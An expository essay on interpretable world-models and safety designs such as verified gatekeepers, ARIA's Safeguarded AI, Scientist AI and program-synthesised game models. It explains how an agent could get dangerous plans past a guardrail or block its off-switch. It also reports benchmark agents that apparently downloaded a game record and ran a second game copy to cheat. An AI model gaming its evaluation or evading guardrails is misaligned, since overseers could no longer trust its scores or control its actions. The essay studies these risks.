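A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit given data, accused Wentworth of idle speculation. He cited work that approximates an opaque model with a decision tree. Anyone can follow the tree's path to a decision, and he counted that as a victory over neural networks. A sceptic replied that a decision tree approximating the language model GPT-3 would still not be very interpretable, because a person could retrace any one decision but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it.

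In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that this exchange conflates. He calls a model simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once, or work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether we can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Wentworth's concern falls under decomposability, which requires each part to have a meaning.

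Lipton notes that simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and in decision trees these can differ enormously. A tree with 40 yes-or-no questions on every path can have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, endpoints. Someone can retrace the path for a single case in a few minutes, but nobody could read the whole tree. So the program-synthesis researcher was right about explaining past decisions, but the sceptic was right about predicting future ones, which matters more to someone who has to approve a powerful agent before it acts.

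Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a network, and those inputs may have no intuitive meaning. The network may work directly on inputs that do have intuitive meaning, such as pixels or medical measurements.

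A weight with a clear and correct label can still mislead, because the label doesn't explain why the weight has its value. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given asthma patients less treatment.

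### A known method of reasoning

Another commenter agreed that large Bayes nets are hard to read but thought neural networks were considerably worse. The commenter argued that if researchers discovered a neural network was running a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on some big Bayes net, that would be huge progress, even if they couldn't interpret the nodes. Someone who builds the system as a Bayes net knows this from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

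An inspector who knows what method a model uses has less to look for. If the algorithm only combines local probabilities to answer a question about the weather, the inspector needn't wonder whether it is also planning something. It is also easier to make guarantees about simpler models. One commenter had trained a small network to approximate a physical system. He could easily have guaranteed smooth behaviour where he had no data if he had used a linear model, but this took considerable effort with a sufficiently complex network.

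How much such a constraint helps an inspector depends on what the nodes may contain. If each node holds only a short table of probabilities, it can contain little that the inspector would not expect. If nodes can hold arbitrary programs, like those AIXI uses as hypotheses, the inspector knows how the system combines the nodes' results but not what each node computes.

### Counting unlabelled parameters

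The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* too strong. He compared models by their unlabelled parameters, which are learned values or nodes that nobody has given a meaning. If a problem takes N of them with deep learning and M with probabilistic programming, in which people write a model as a program containing uncertain quantities, Byrnes thought it plausible that M is much smaller than N. The probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but basically neither is interpretable if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion.

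The ratio is 1,000 in both cases, but what matters is whether a person could interpret the smaller number of parameters. If interpreting one parameter takes an hour, a person could interpret five in a morning and 5,000 in about two and a half years of full-time work, while a trillion would take a million people more than 500 years.

Byrnes expected a general AI built from probabilistic programs to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data. Nobody has built such a system. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a probabilistic model would need far fewer parameters than the alternative. He thought a probabilistic model could be small only when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything in them. Otherwise, he expected both approaches to need about the same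 number of parameters.

Supplying the labels wouldn't remove the problem of size. One participant imagined a Bayes net of a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. He would find it somewhat easier to interpret than a neural network but wouldn't trust it with decisions about the fate of humanity. The reader would know what each node meant but still be unable to work out their combined effect.

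### Large models that people can read

Some very large models are still readable. A researcher in probabilistic programming gave three counterexamples to a commenter's proposal that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. They were Unity, a game engine that can simulate a physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's software for computing how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the global spread of epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands any of them completely, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models.

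These examples refute the claim about usefulness. They also suggest why size alone doesn't make a model impossible to understand. People wrote these programs in parts, so someone who wants to know how an epidemic simulator handles air travel can look for the part that deals with it. A model with a trillion nodes inferred from data might not be divided this way.

The critics then retreated to the narrower claim that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for general intelligence. Optics and the spread of disease have well-developed theories that programmers can write down. A general world-model would also have to include facts like the colour of tyres, the rules of etiquette, and hunches about which theorem to try on a mathematical problem. Experts often can't put their hunches into words, so it is unclear how these would be labelled. The probabilistic-programming researcher hoped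 that language models could help name the parts of generated programs, but a plausible name would still need to be checked with McDermott's test.

In *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the Bayesian statistics language Stan, one contributor said that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" if their authors don't write them to be understood. The contributor added that authors can make their models clear and that people generally expect them to, a view that fits these examples well.

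### When a short list of rules is enough

The best evidence for readable models comes from narrower tasks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth when the data are tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or income. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates:

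- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases the list predicts no arrest. Nobody wrote these rules by hand. A program called CORELS searched for the list f with the lowest value of

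(fraction of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes errors in at least 1% of the cases. The rules are an explicit representation, and anyone can check their symbols against a person's records, so they have both traceability and grounding. Keeping the list short also makes data-entry errors less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

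The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin explains, experts designed COMPAS, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her evidence about learned models comes from a 2018 credit-scoring competition, in which interpretable models did as well as opaque ones, and a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, in which different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the grid results helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

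Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and suspects that a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. She therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), describes a version of the rule in which whoever deploys an opaque model must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the review, this version would rarely, if ever, allow opaque models in such decisions.

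Rudin acknowledges that images are harder, because a short list of pixels explains nothing. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A person can see which two heads the network compared, but may not know which features made them count as alike, because the network has learned its own measure of similarity.

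Rudin's case is convincing for decisions such as whether to grant a loan, where people already understand the inputs and a short rule may predict almost as well as any model trained on the same data. Lipton's and Wentworth's warnings apply when a model is very large or has to form its own categories. The warehouse robot could face both situations. It might predict late deliveries from a few columns for distance, weight and weather, but it may need a model that forms its own categories to recognise a torn parcel in a camera image.

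Researchers can push a learning program toward readable structure in the harder cases too. A commenter on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimated that a light push has almost no effect, and that a push strong enough to help, such as forcing most of a network's values to be zero, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Lipton thought such trade-offs need a good justification, since a model that doctors trust because they can follow it may help their patients less than a more accurate one.

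## Explicit models without a maximising agent

An agent with a perfectly readable world-model can still block its own off-switch if it always takes the highest-scoring action. Some researchers therefore want to keep the readable model and drop the agent that maximises over it. The model could serve as a test that another system's plans must pass, or it could only answer questions. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, for example, wants to build a readable world-model with no agent attached.

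### Plans that come with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which a system may act only if a verifier can show that it is safe enough. Its co-authors include Omohundro, who had once expected powerful systems of almost any design to become expected utility maximisers.

The designs combine a world-model and a specification with a verifier, which has to show that a plan meets the specification in the world that the model describes. The specification also sets how large a chance of a violation people will accept. In a simple case, with π for the plan, m for the world-model and δ for the highest acceptable probability, the condition is

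P(violation | π, p) ≤ δ for every p in m

Each p assigns probabilities to events. The model may contain many such p, because people often don't know the exact probabilities.

The system that proposes the plan can be a neural network that nobody understands, because approval depends only on the plan and its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Eric Drexler's earlier Open Agency Model with the separation between specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple called his own earlier plan along these lines the Open Agency Architecture.

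They also explain why the world-model may be easier to make readable than the network. The rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, a readable model of a warehouse might be easier to produce than a readable network that works well in one, though they call this an empirical question.

### A route with ten crossings

Suppose people share the aisles with the warehouse robot, and the engineer will accept at most a 0.5% chance of a collision per delivery. According to her world-model, the probability that a worker steps out at any given crossing is at most 0.02, whatever happened at earlier crossings, and the probability that the robot's camera misses that worker is at most 0.01. The robot always stops for a worker it detects, so the risk of a collision at each crossing is at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002.

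A neural network proposes a route with ten crossings. It also has to supply a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. Here the certificate is a function V that gives every situation a number. V is 1 after a collision, and 0.0002 × k when the robot has k crossings ahead of it. The checker confirms that V never rises on average at a crossing:

0.0002 × 1 + 0.9998 × 0.0002 × (k − 1) ≤ 0.0002 × k

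With 10 crossings, V starts at 0.0002 × 10 = 0.002, so its average at the end of the route can't exceed that. Each delivery that ends in a collision counts as 1 in that average, so at most 0.2% of deliveries can end in one. The checker approves this route but would reject one with 30 crossings, because V would start at 0.006.

This method is hardly necessary for ten crossings, but it can also work for systems with too many possible futures to list. Finding a suitable V for such a system may take a powerful network a long time. Checking V is much easier, and a V that doesn't work will fail the inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the network.

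When nobody can find a proof, the verifier may have to provide something weaker. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 8 is a search through possible inputs that also reports how much it hasn't yet covered.

The checker treats a 0.1% risk and a 0.2% risk alike, since both are under the limit. The broom blocked its switch for an extra 0.009, but if Mickey required only a 90% chance of a full cauldron, plain filling would pass and blocking the switch would gain the broom nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with no upper limit for a similar reason. They want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely. But a plan that fills the cauldron and also blocks the switch would pass too, unless the specification forbids it. The network still chooses among the plans that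 pass.

### A valid proof and an unsafe route

Suppose that on winter afternoons low sun shines through the loading door, and the camera misses half of the workers who step out. The real risk at each crossing is then up to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Over ten crossings it can reach 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, which is 19 times the limit. The proof is still valid because every inequality in it is true of the world-model, so the checker would approve the same route again even after a collision.

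Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world-model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. The engineer has to estimate ε from experience, since it can't be derived from a proof about the model.

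One remedy is to approve the robot for a short period and require a new proof before it continues. Another is to compare observations with the world-model while the robot works, and to hand control to a simpler backup system if the two don't match. The warehouse robot could just stop, but a self-driving car in traffic needs a backup that can bring it to safety. The monitor would also need a second sensor to catch the problem with the sun, because workers the camera misses don't appear in its data.

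### Whether the world fits into the model

A world-model accurate enough for a safety proof may seem impossible to write, because people who tried to write common sense in logic never finished listing the exceptions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include uncertainty about itself. The engineer could allow for a wider range of camera errors and require the proof to hold for the worst errors in that range. The table shows what she would lose by doing this under the 0.5% limit.

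| Highest miss rate in the model | Risk at one crossing | Bound for ten crossings | Longest route the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.2% | 25 crossings |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 1% | 5 crossings |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10% | No crossings |

A model cautious enough to account for the low sun would keep the robot away from every crossing. The modeller could recover some of the lost routes by adding the time of day to the model, but only if she had thought of the sun.

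Human behaviour raises the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and very accurate, since such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest that the model should contain a set of things a person might do, and that a plan should be safe for all of them. Including a last-moment run into the robot's path would rule out almost every route, but if the set leaves this out, the proof doesn't cover a worker who does it.

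They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it carries out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate world-model, so accurate world-models must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could read one, since the dangerous AI's own model might be opaque.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world-model makes these explicit. Testing, for instance, assumes that the future will resemble the tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. This is a convincing reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that people can write down enough of them to prove anything useful about a system that deals with the whole economy.

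The specification is easier to write for some systems than for others. An engineer can require a car not to hit anyone without defining what it takes for the car's vision network to recognise a pedestrian. Specifying harm in general is much harder. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel five minutes late when another route would have been on time. This counts as harm if the default is punctual delivery, but not if the default is an hour's delay. Someone therefore has to choose the default and assign a utility to every outcome, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing a utility function. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition in a complex world-model would be very difficult.

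### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed this idea with £59 million. As the programme's director, Dalrymple set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He wanted to build a "gatekeeper" from existing AI models. Some would help experts write the world-model and the specification, some would search for proofs, and another would learn to control the system in a way that was easy to verify. One possible specification limited the probability that the controller would injure someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

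Every proof depended on the world-models, so human teams would have to audit them. Dalrymple wanted a common language in which experts and AI systems could write a separate model for each application, instead of the single ontology, fixed in advance, that early AI researchers had hoped for. He looked for applications that scientists already understood and that stayed predictable after small disturbances, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Choosing such applications avoids much of the objection about complexity, but limits how far a success would generalise.

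The thesis was a response to three doubts: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a system with formal safety guarantees couldn't compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use it. Dalrymple hoped that good results would persuade rival developers to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought this could be rational for them if the approach could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and if verified AI provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

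By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One wanted to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance the British grid.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA later also cancelled the next round of physical applications. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

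Nora Ammann then took over as director. In a new thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. She also wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely", and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

These changes are little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing a team, so the cancellation did not follow a failed experiment. If Dalrymple is right that ordinary models will soon be able to write models and search for proofs, his plan has become technically easier, but its strategic prospects look worse because developers have less reason to accept a gatekeeper when their rivals can get powerful AI without one.

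The programme now concentrates on software, where a world-model is easier to write than one for a power grid. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons, not a failure to model the physical world. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For now, proofs about software can't resolve the doubt about specifying safety in the physical world.

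### What proofs about software cover

ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. In its call for them, described in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asked whether AI could extend formal proof to industry-grade software at a useful speed.

A team at Google DeepMind has since used AI agents to prove that compiled encryption code from the messaging app Signal matches its specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof code for the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to connect that mathematics to the program's instructions. They flagged one per cent of the code for people to review. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The proof correctly failed on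 older versions with known faults.

The world-model describes a processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of the operating system. People designed all of these and could therefore state their rules fairly completely. The proof covers only parts of the app's protocol, and it wouldn't stop a thief from reading messages on an unlocked phone. Even the hardware can behave differently from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the chips, so they want proofs that extend down to the hardware, with sensors and processors that reveal tampering.

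A proof may also fail to match the program that people run. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. The team doesn't promise that all three agree, and someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve could help a regulator confirm that a company is using the model it submitted for approval, but a reply from the right model can still be false or dangerous. Generating the proof also takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the model.

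If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will have to put more of their effort into what the proofs assume. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, and wants tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She leaves open how much AI can help, since this depends partly on how reliable and well aligned it is. The checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it can't detect that the AI conveniently left something out of the world-model.

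### Scientist AI

The gatekeeper allows an agent but restricts what it can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that isn't an agent. This system, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI.

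The system doesn't pick a single theory. It weights each theory T by how probable the data make it, and averages over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ(T) P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose the warehouse has a new floor coating, and we want the probability that the robot will injure a worker if it drives at full speed. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, is that the coating changes nothing, which makes the probability 0.001. Another, with a weight of 0.1, is that the coating is slippery, which makes it 0.2. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, so a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% risk would stop the robot. Hibbard's agent would have gone ahead because it relies on the single best model, which here is the first theory.

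No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to keep the theories readable by favouring those that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. The design would then combine explicit theories with an opaque method for finding and weighing them. Wentworth's doubts about labels still apply, because a theory can pass this translation test even if its words don't refer to what a reader thinks they do.

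Bengio and colleagues want their AI system to explain what people write instead of imitating it, since imitation could teach it to deceive. They would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world and has only one best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it more accurate and safer.

Even honest predictions can change what they predict. A forecast that a candidate will win may persuade some of her supporters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes any benefit from choosing a forecast for its effects. It also makes the answer less useful to people who intend to act on it, because the answer leaves out the effects of their reading it.

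Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument. In training, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from a text without accepting the writer's opinions as facts. Training also never rewards an answer for its consequences in the world, which LawZero calls consequence invariance. To cause serious harm, the system would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many questions, and training does not push it to do so. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The value of this mathematical result for a real system depends on whether the system's training meets those conditions.

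### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent by writing a short program that queries the predictor for each action's probability of achieving some goal and then applies the broom's decision rule. The predictor has no goals, but the combined system could still block its off-switch, and more accurate predictions would make it better at doing so.

LawZero replies that if a system needs to search the web or use other tools, separate code that people can audit should take those actions. A guardrail would block any answer whose estimated risk was too high. This protects against a predictor that becomes an agent unnoticed, but not against an owner who wants an agent and removes the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous agents, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that technical solutions aren't enough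 unless people adopt them worldwide.

An agent can also get dangerous plans past a guardrail that stays in place. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. If an agent submits 10,000 different dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Stopping the agent after its first few rejected plans would help, but not against an agent that can predict the guardrail's errors and submits only the plan that will pass.

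Scientific research would test the distinction between predicting and acting. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can help to design experiments without being an agent. If the system rates experiments by how much they would reveal and a scientist chooses among them, the system has only answered questions. If it also runs the top-rated experiment, it becomes much like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which did not use the delusion box but still acted to achieve its goal.

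A developer could also break consequence invariance by accident. Suppose a company trains ten predictors exactly as LawZero recommends, sells access to all of them, and keeps the one whose customers return most often. The company has then selected a predictor for its effects on people, even though the training never rewarded such effects.

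## Learning an explicit model instead of writing it by hand

Gatekeepers and safety proofs depend on a world-model that people can read, and decades of work on Cyc suggest that people can't write a general one by hand. Program synthesis might produce one. Language models have made this approach more practical because they can generate whole programs, which a computer then runs and checks against observations.

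### A program for a small grid

Suppose the warehouse robot has to learn the rules of a practice area five squares wide and three squares high. The pair (1, 2) means column 1, row 2, counting rows from the top. The robot starts at (1, 2), a crate stands at (3, 2), and the goal is to get the crate to (5, 2). A language model guesses a first program, which moves the robot one square in the chosen direction and changes nothing else. The robot then tries four actions:

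| Action | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Robot at (2, 2) | Robot at (2, 2) |
| Right | Robot at (3, 2), crate at (3, 2) | Robot at (3, 2), crate at (4, 2) |
| Up | Robot at (3, 1) | Robot at (3, 1) |
| Up | Robot at (3, 0) | Robot at (3, 1) |

The program gets the second and fourth actions wrong. The language model receives the program with these two errors, and adds the rules that the robot pushes a crate it walks into and that walls stop the robot. The new program reproduces all four observations. A planner can now try out moves in the program instead of on the real grid, and it finds that going down and then right pushes the crate to (5, 2). In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

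```
program = language_model("Guess the rules of this grid")
log = results of a few trial actions
while the goal is not reached:
    errors = entries in log that program gets wrong
    if there are errors:
        program = language_model("Correct these errors", program, errors)
    else:
        plan = search(program, goal), or new trial actions if there is no plan
        carry out plan, add each result to log, stop if a prediction fails
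```

A program that fits the log may still be wrong about new situations. The robot has never pushed a crate against a wall, so a program in which crates pass through walls fits equally well. A program that only stores the four results also fits. Designers therefore favour short programs, which must use general rules because they have no room for a list of cases.

### Worlds with ready-made objects

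WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang and colleagues, used a loop of this kind and wrote its model as one large Python program. PoE-World, from 2025, combined many small programs and could handle Atari games. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) points out that both systems were designed to receive the state of the world as a list of objects. For the Atari games, software from a separate project could already extract such lists.

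Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of a survival game in which zombies chase the player. A language model explores the game only to discover as many of its rules as possible. OneLife then prompts a language model to write small laws, each with a precondition and an effect on a few quantities. A fight with a zombie produces several laws, such as one for the player's loss of health and one for the zombie's movement.

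Zombies move partly at random, so the laws give probabilities. If several laws apply to the same quantity o, OneLife multiplies their predictions:

P(o = v | s, a) ∝ Π(i) φᵢ(o = v | s, a)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability that law i gives to the value v, θᵢ is a weight that OneLife fits to its observations, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the only relevant law says that a zombie moves towards the player with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2. A weight of 1 does not change these probabilities. A weight of 2 turns them into 0.64 and 0.04, or 0.94 and 0.06 after scaling. A weight of 0 makes both 0.5, so OneLife can cancel the effect of a useless law by giving it this weight. A person can read every law and its weight.

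To test the result, Khan and colleagues had models rank possible next states of the game, some of which broke its rules. A model scored 1 if it ranked the true state first, 1/2 if second, and so on. OneLife beat PoE-World on 16 of 23 game mechanics. The test favours OneLife somewhat, because PoE-World's designers assumed plentiful data and guidance from people. Khan and colleagues could also identify the better of several strategies by simulating them in OneLife's model.

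Khan and colleagues (2026) described the game in Python rather than PDDL, a standard language for planning programs. In the conference version of the paper, they explain that the PDDL descriptions became too large and that language models were much worse at writing the probabilistic version of PDDL. So the choice of notation depended partly on a neural network's training data.

### Unfamiliar games

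ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because it supplies no list of objects. In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to work out, without instructions, what its actions do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 out of 100.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent built from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The agent keeps a Python model of the game and tests it by replaying everything that has happened so far. It then rewrites the model to replace special cases with shared rules. While the agent carries out a plan, a supplied program compares each new frame with the model's prediction and stops the plan at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved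 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, added two further stores of knowledge. One holds notes in English, for guesses too vague to write as code. The other counts how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. Suppose crates on a new level move in four pushes out of eight. The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the model is treating two different situations as the same. OPINE-World measures this with

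q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n) and η = H(q) / log m

where C(e) is the number of times effect e has occurred, n is the number of trials, m is the number of possible effects, and H is entropy, which is largest when all effects are equally likely. With four successes and four failures, both effects have q = 5/10 and η is 1, its maximum. If it turns out that red crates always move and blue ones never do, η falls to 0.65 for each colour, and it keeps falling as evidence accumulates. The system looks for a distinction like this one and adds it to the model. It is a small, automatic extension of the ontology, which the situation calculus left to the programmer.

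With the language model Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 and solved 20 of the 25 games. The language model scored 1.5 by itself. Without the counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2 and solved 12 games. In several games, this version kept repeating familiar moves and never tried the interaction it needed.

A later experiment suggests that an explicit world-model makes less difference than the jump from 1.5 to 78.4 seems to show. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four agents. The first had to maintain only an English description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, in any form. The third also simplified its program regularly, and the fourth also tested its program against the log with tools that Rodionov supplied. The table leaves out the third agent. The table's last column shows how many times as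 much computing the fourth agent used as the first, estimated roughly from the amount of text processed.

| Language model and effort | Description only | Program | Simplified and tested program | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 3.3 |
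| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not run | 99.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not run | 98.8 | 3.4 |

The agent with the tested program came first every time. But GPT-5.5 did worse with an untested program than with only a description, and at maximum effort GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with only a description. A better language model usually helped more than a better way of storing knowledge. All the agents could write and run short scripts, so the experiment measures the value of maintaining a program rather than the value of using code at all. Courtis and colleagues used a different language model, but some of their gain may likewise come from giving it somewhere to keep notes and run code.

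Each agent played each game only once, and Rodionov warns that scores can vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents, but they could still have recognised a game from its pictures.

### Readable code with an opaque author

An inspector can read, correct and rerun the finished Python model, but she can't read the network that wrote it. In Rodionov's agents, the same network also picks the actions. Rodionov prompts it to plan with its program, but nothing forces it to, so the program may be accurate and still have little to do with why the agent acts as it does.

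Rodionov found examples of this while checking for cheating. In an early version of his set-up, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of the game, or related material, from the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without affecting its score. He closed these loopholes and discarded the results. An inspector reading a Python model of the game's walls and crates would not have discovered either plan, because both relied on knowledge of things outside the game.

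A fixed planner that chose every action from the program alone would make the agent's actions as traceable as the warehouse robot's. But the agent would lose any knowledge that is in the network and not in the program, which may be a large part of what makes these agents good at unfamiliar games.

### What the test worlds leave out

The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and advance in separate steps. OneLife's survival game has random events, but OneLife receives the game's complete state. A warehouse robot has neither advantage. It can't see glue under a parcel, and its camera delivers millions of pixels instead of a list of parcels. In practice, a neural network would have to find the parcels in the picture before any readable rule could apply to them.

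Testing against the log would also be harder. In a game, a prediction is wrong if even one cell differs from the observation. Two photographs of the same shelf always differ slightly, so someone would have to decide which differences count as errors. If the test ignores small marks on a box, the model can pass without representing torn parcels.

Courtis and colleagues say that their system would need substantial changes to handle random or continuous worlds, and that a model that fits past observations may still be wrong about objects the agent has never encountered. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has that problem. The robot has learned its way around the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the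 forklifts that drive there.

Delgrange proposes that a world-model should carry an estimate of its own reliability for each area, so that a verifier can refuse to certify the shortcut. A language model would write the world-model in a formal language. A model checker, which tests whether such a model meets a specification, would then return any counterexamples for correction. This would connect program synthesis with the safety proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Delgrange presents the proposal as a research vision and reports no experiments.

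### A model of the whole world

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes an agentless world-model that would cover far more than a game. It would contain enough knowledge to solve the problem of dangerous AI, for example by showing how to interpret neural networks fully or how to increase human intelligence. He expects reading it to be like understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be hard but wouldn't require anyone to invent a new science.

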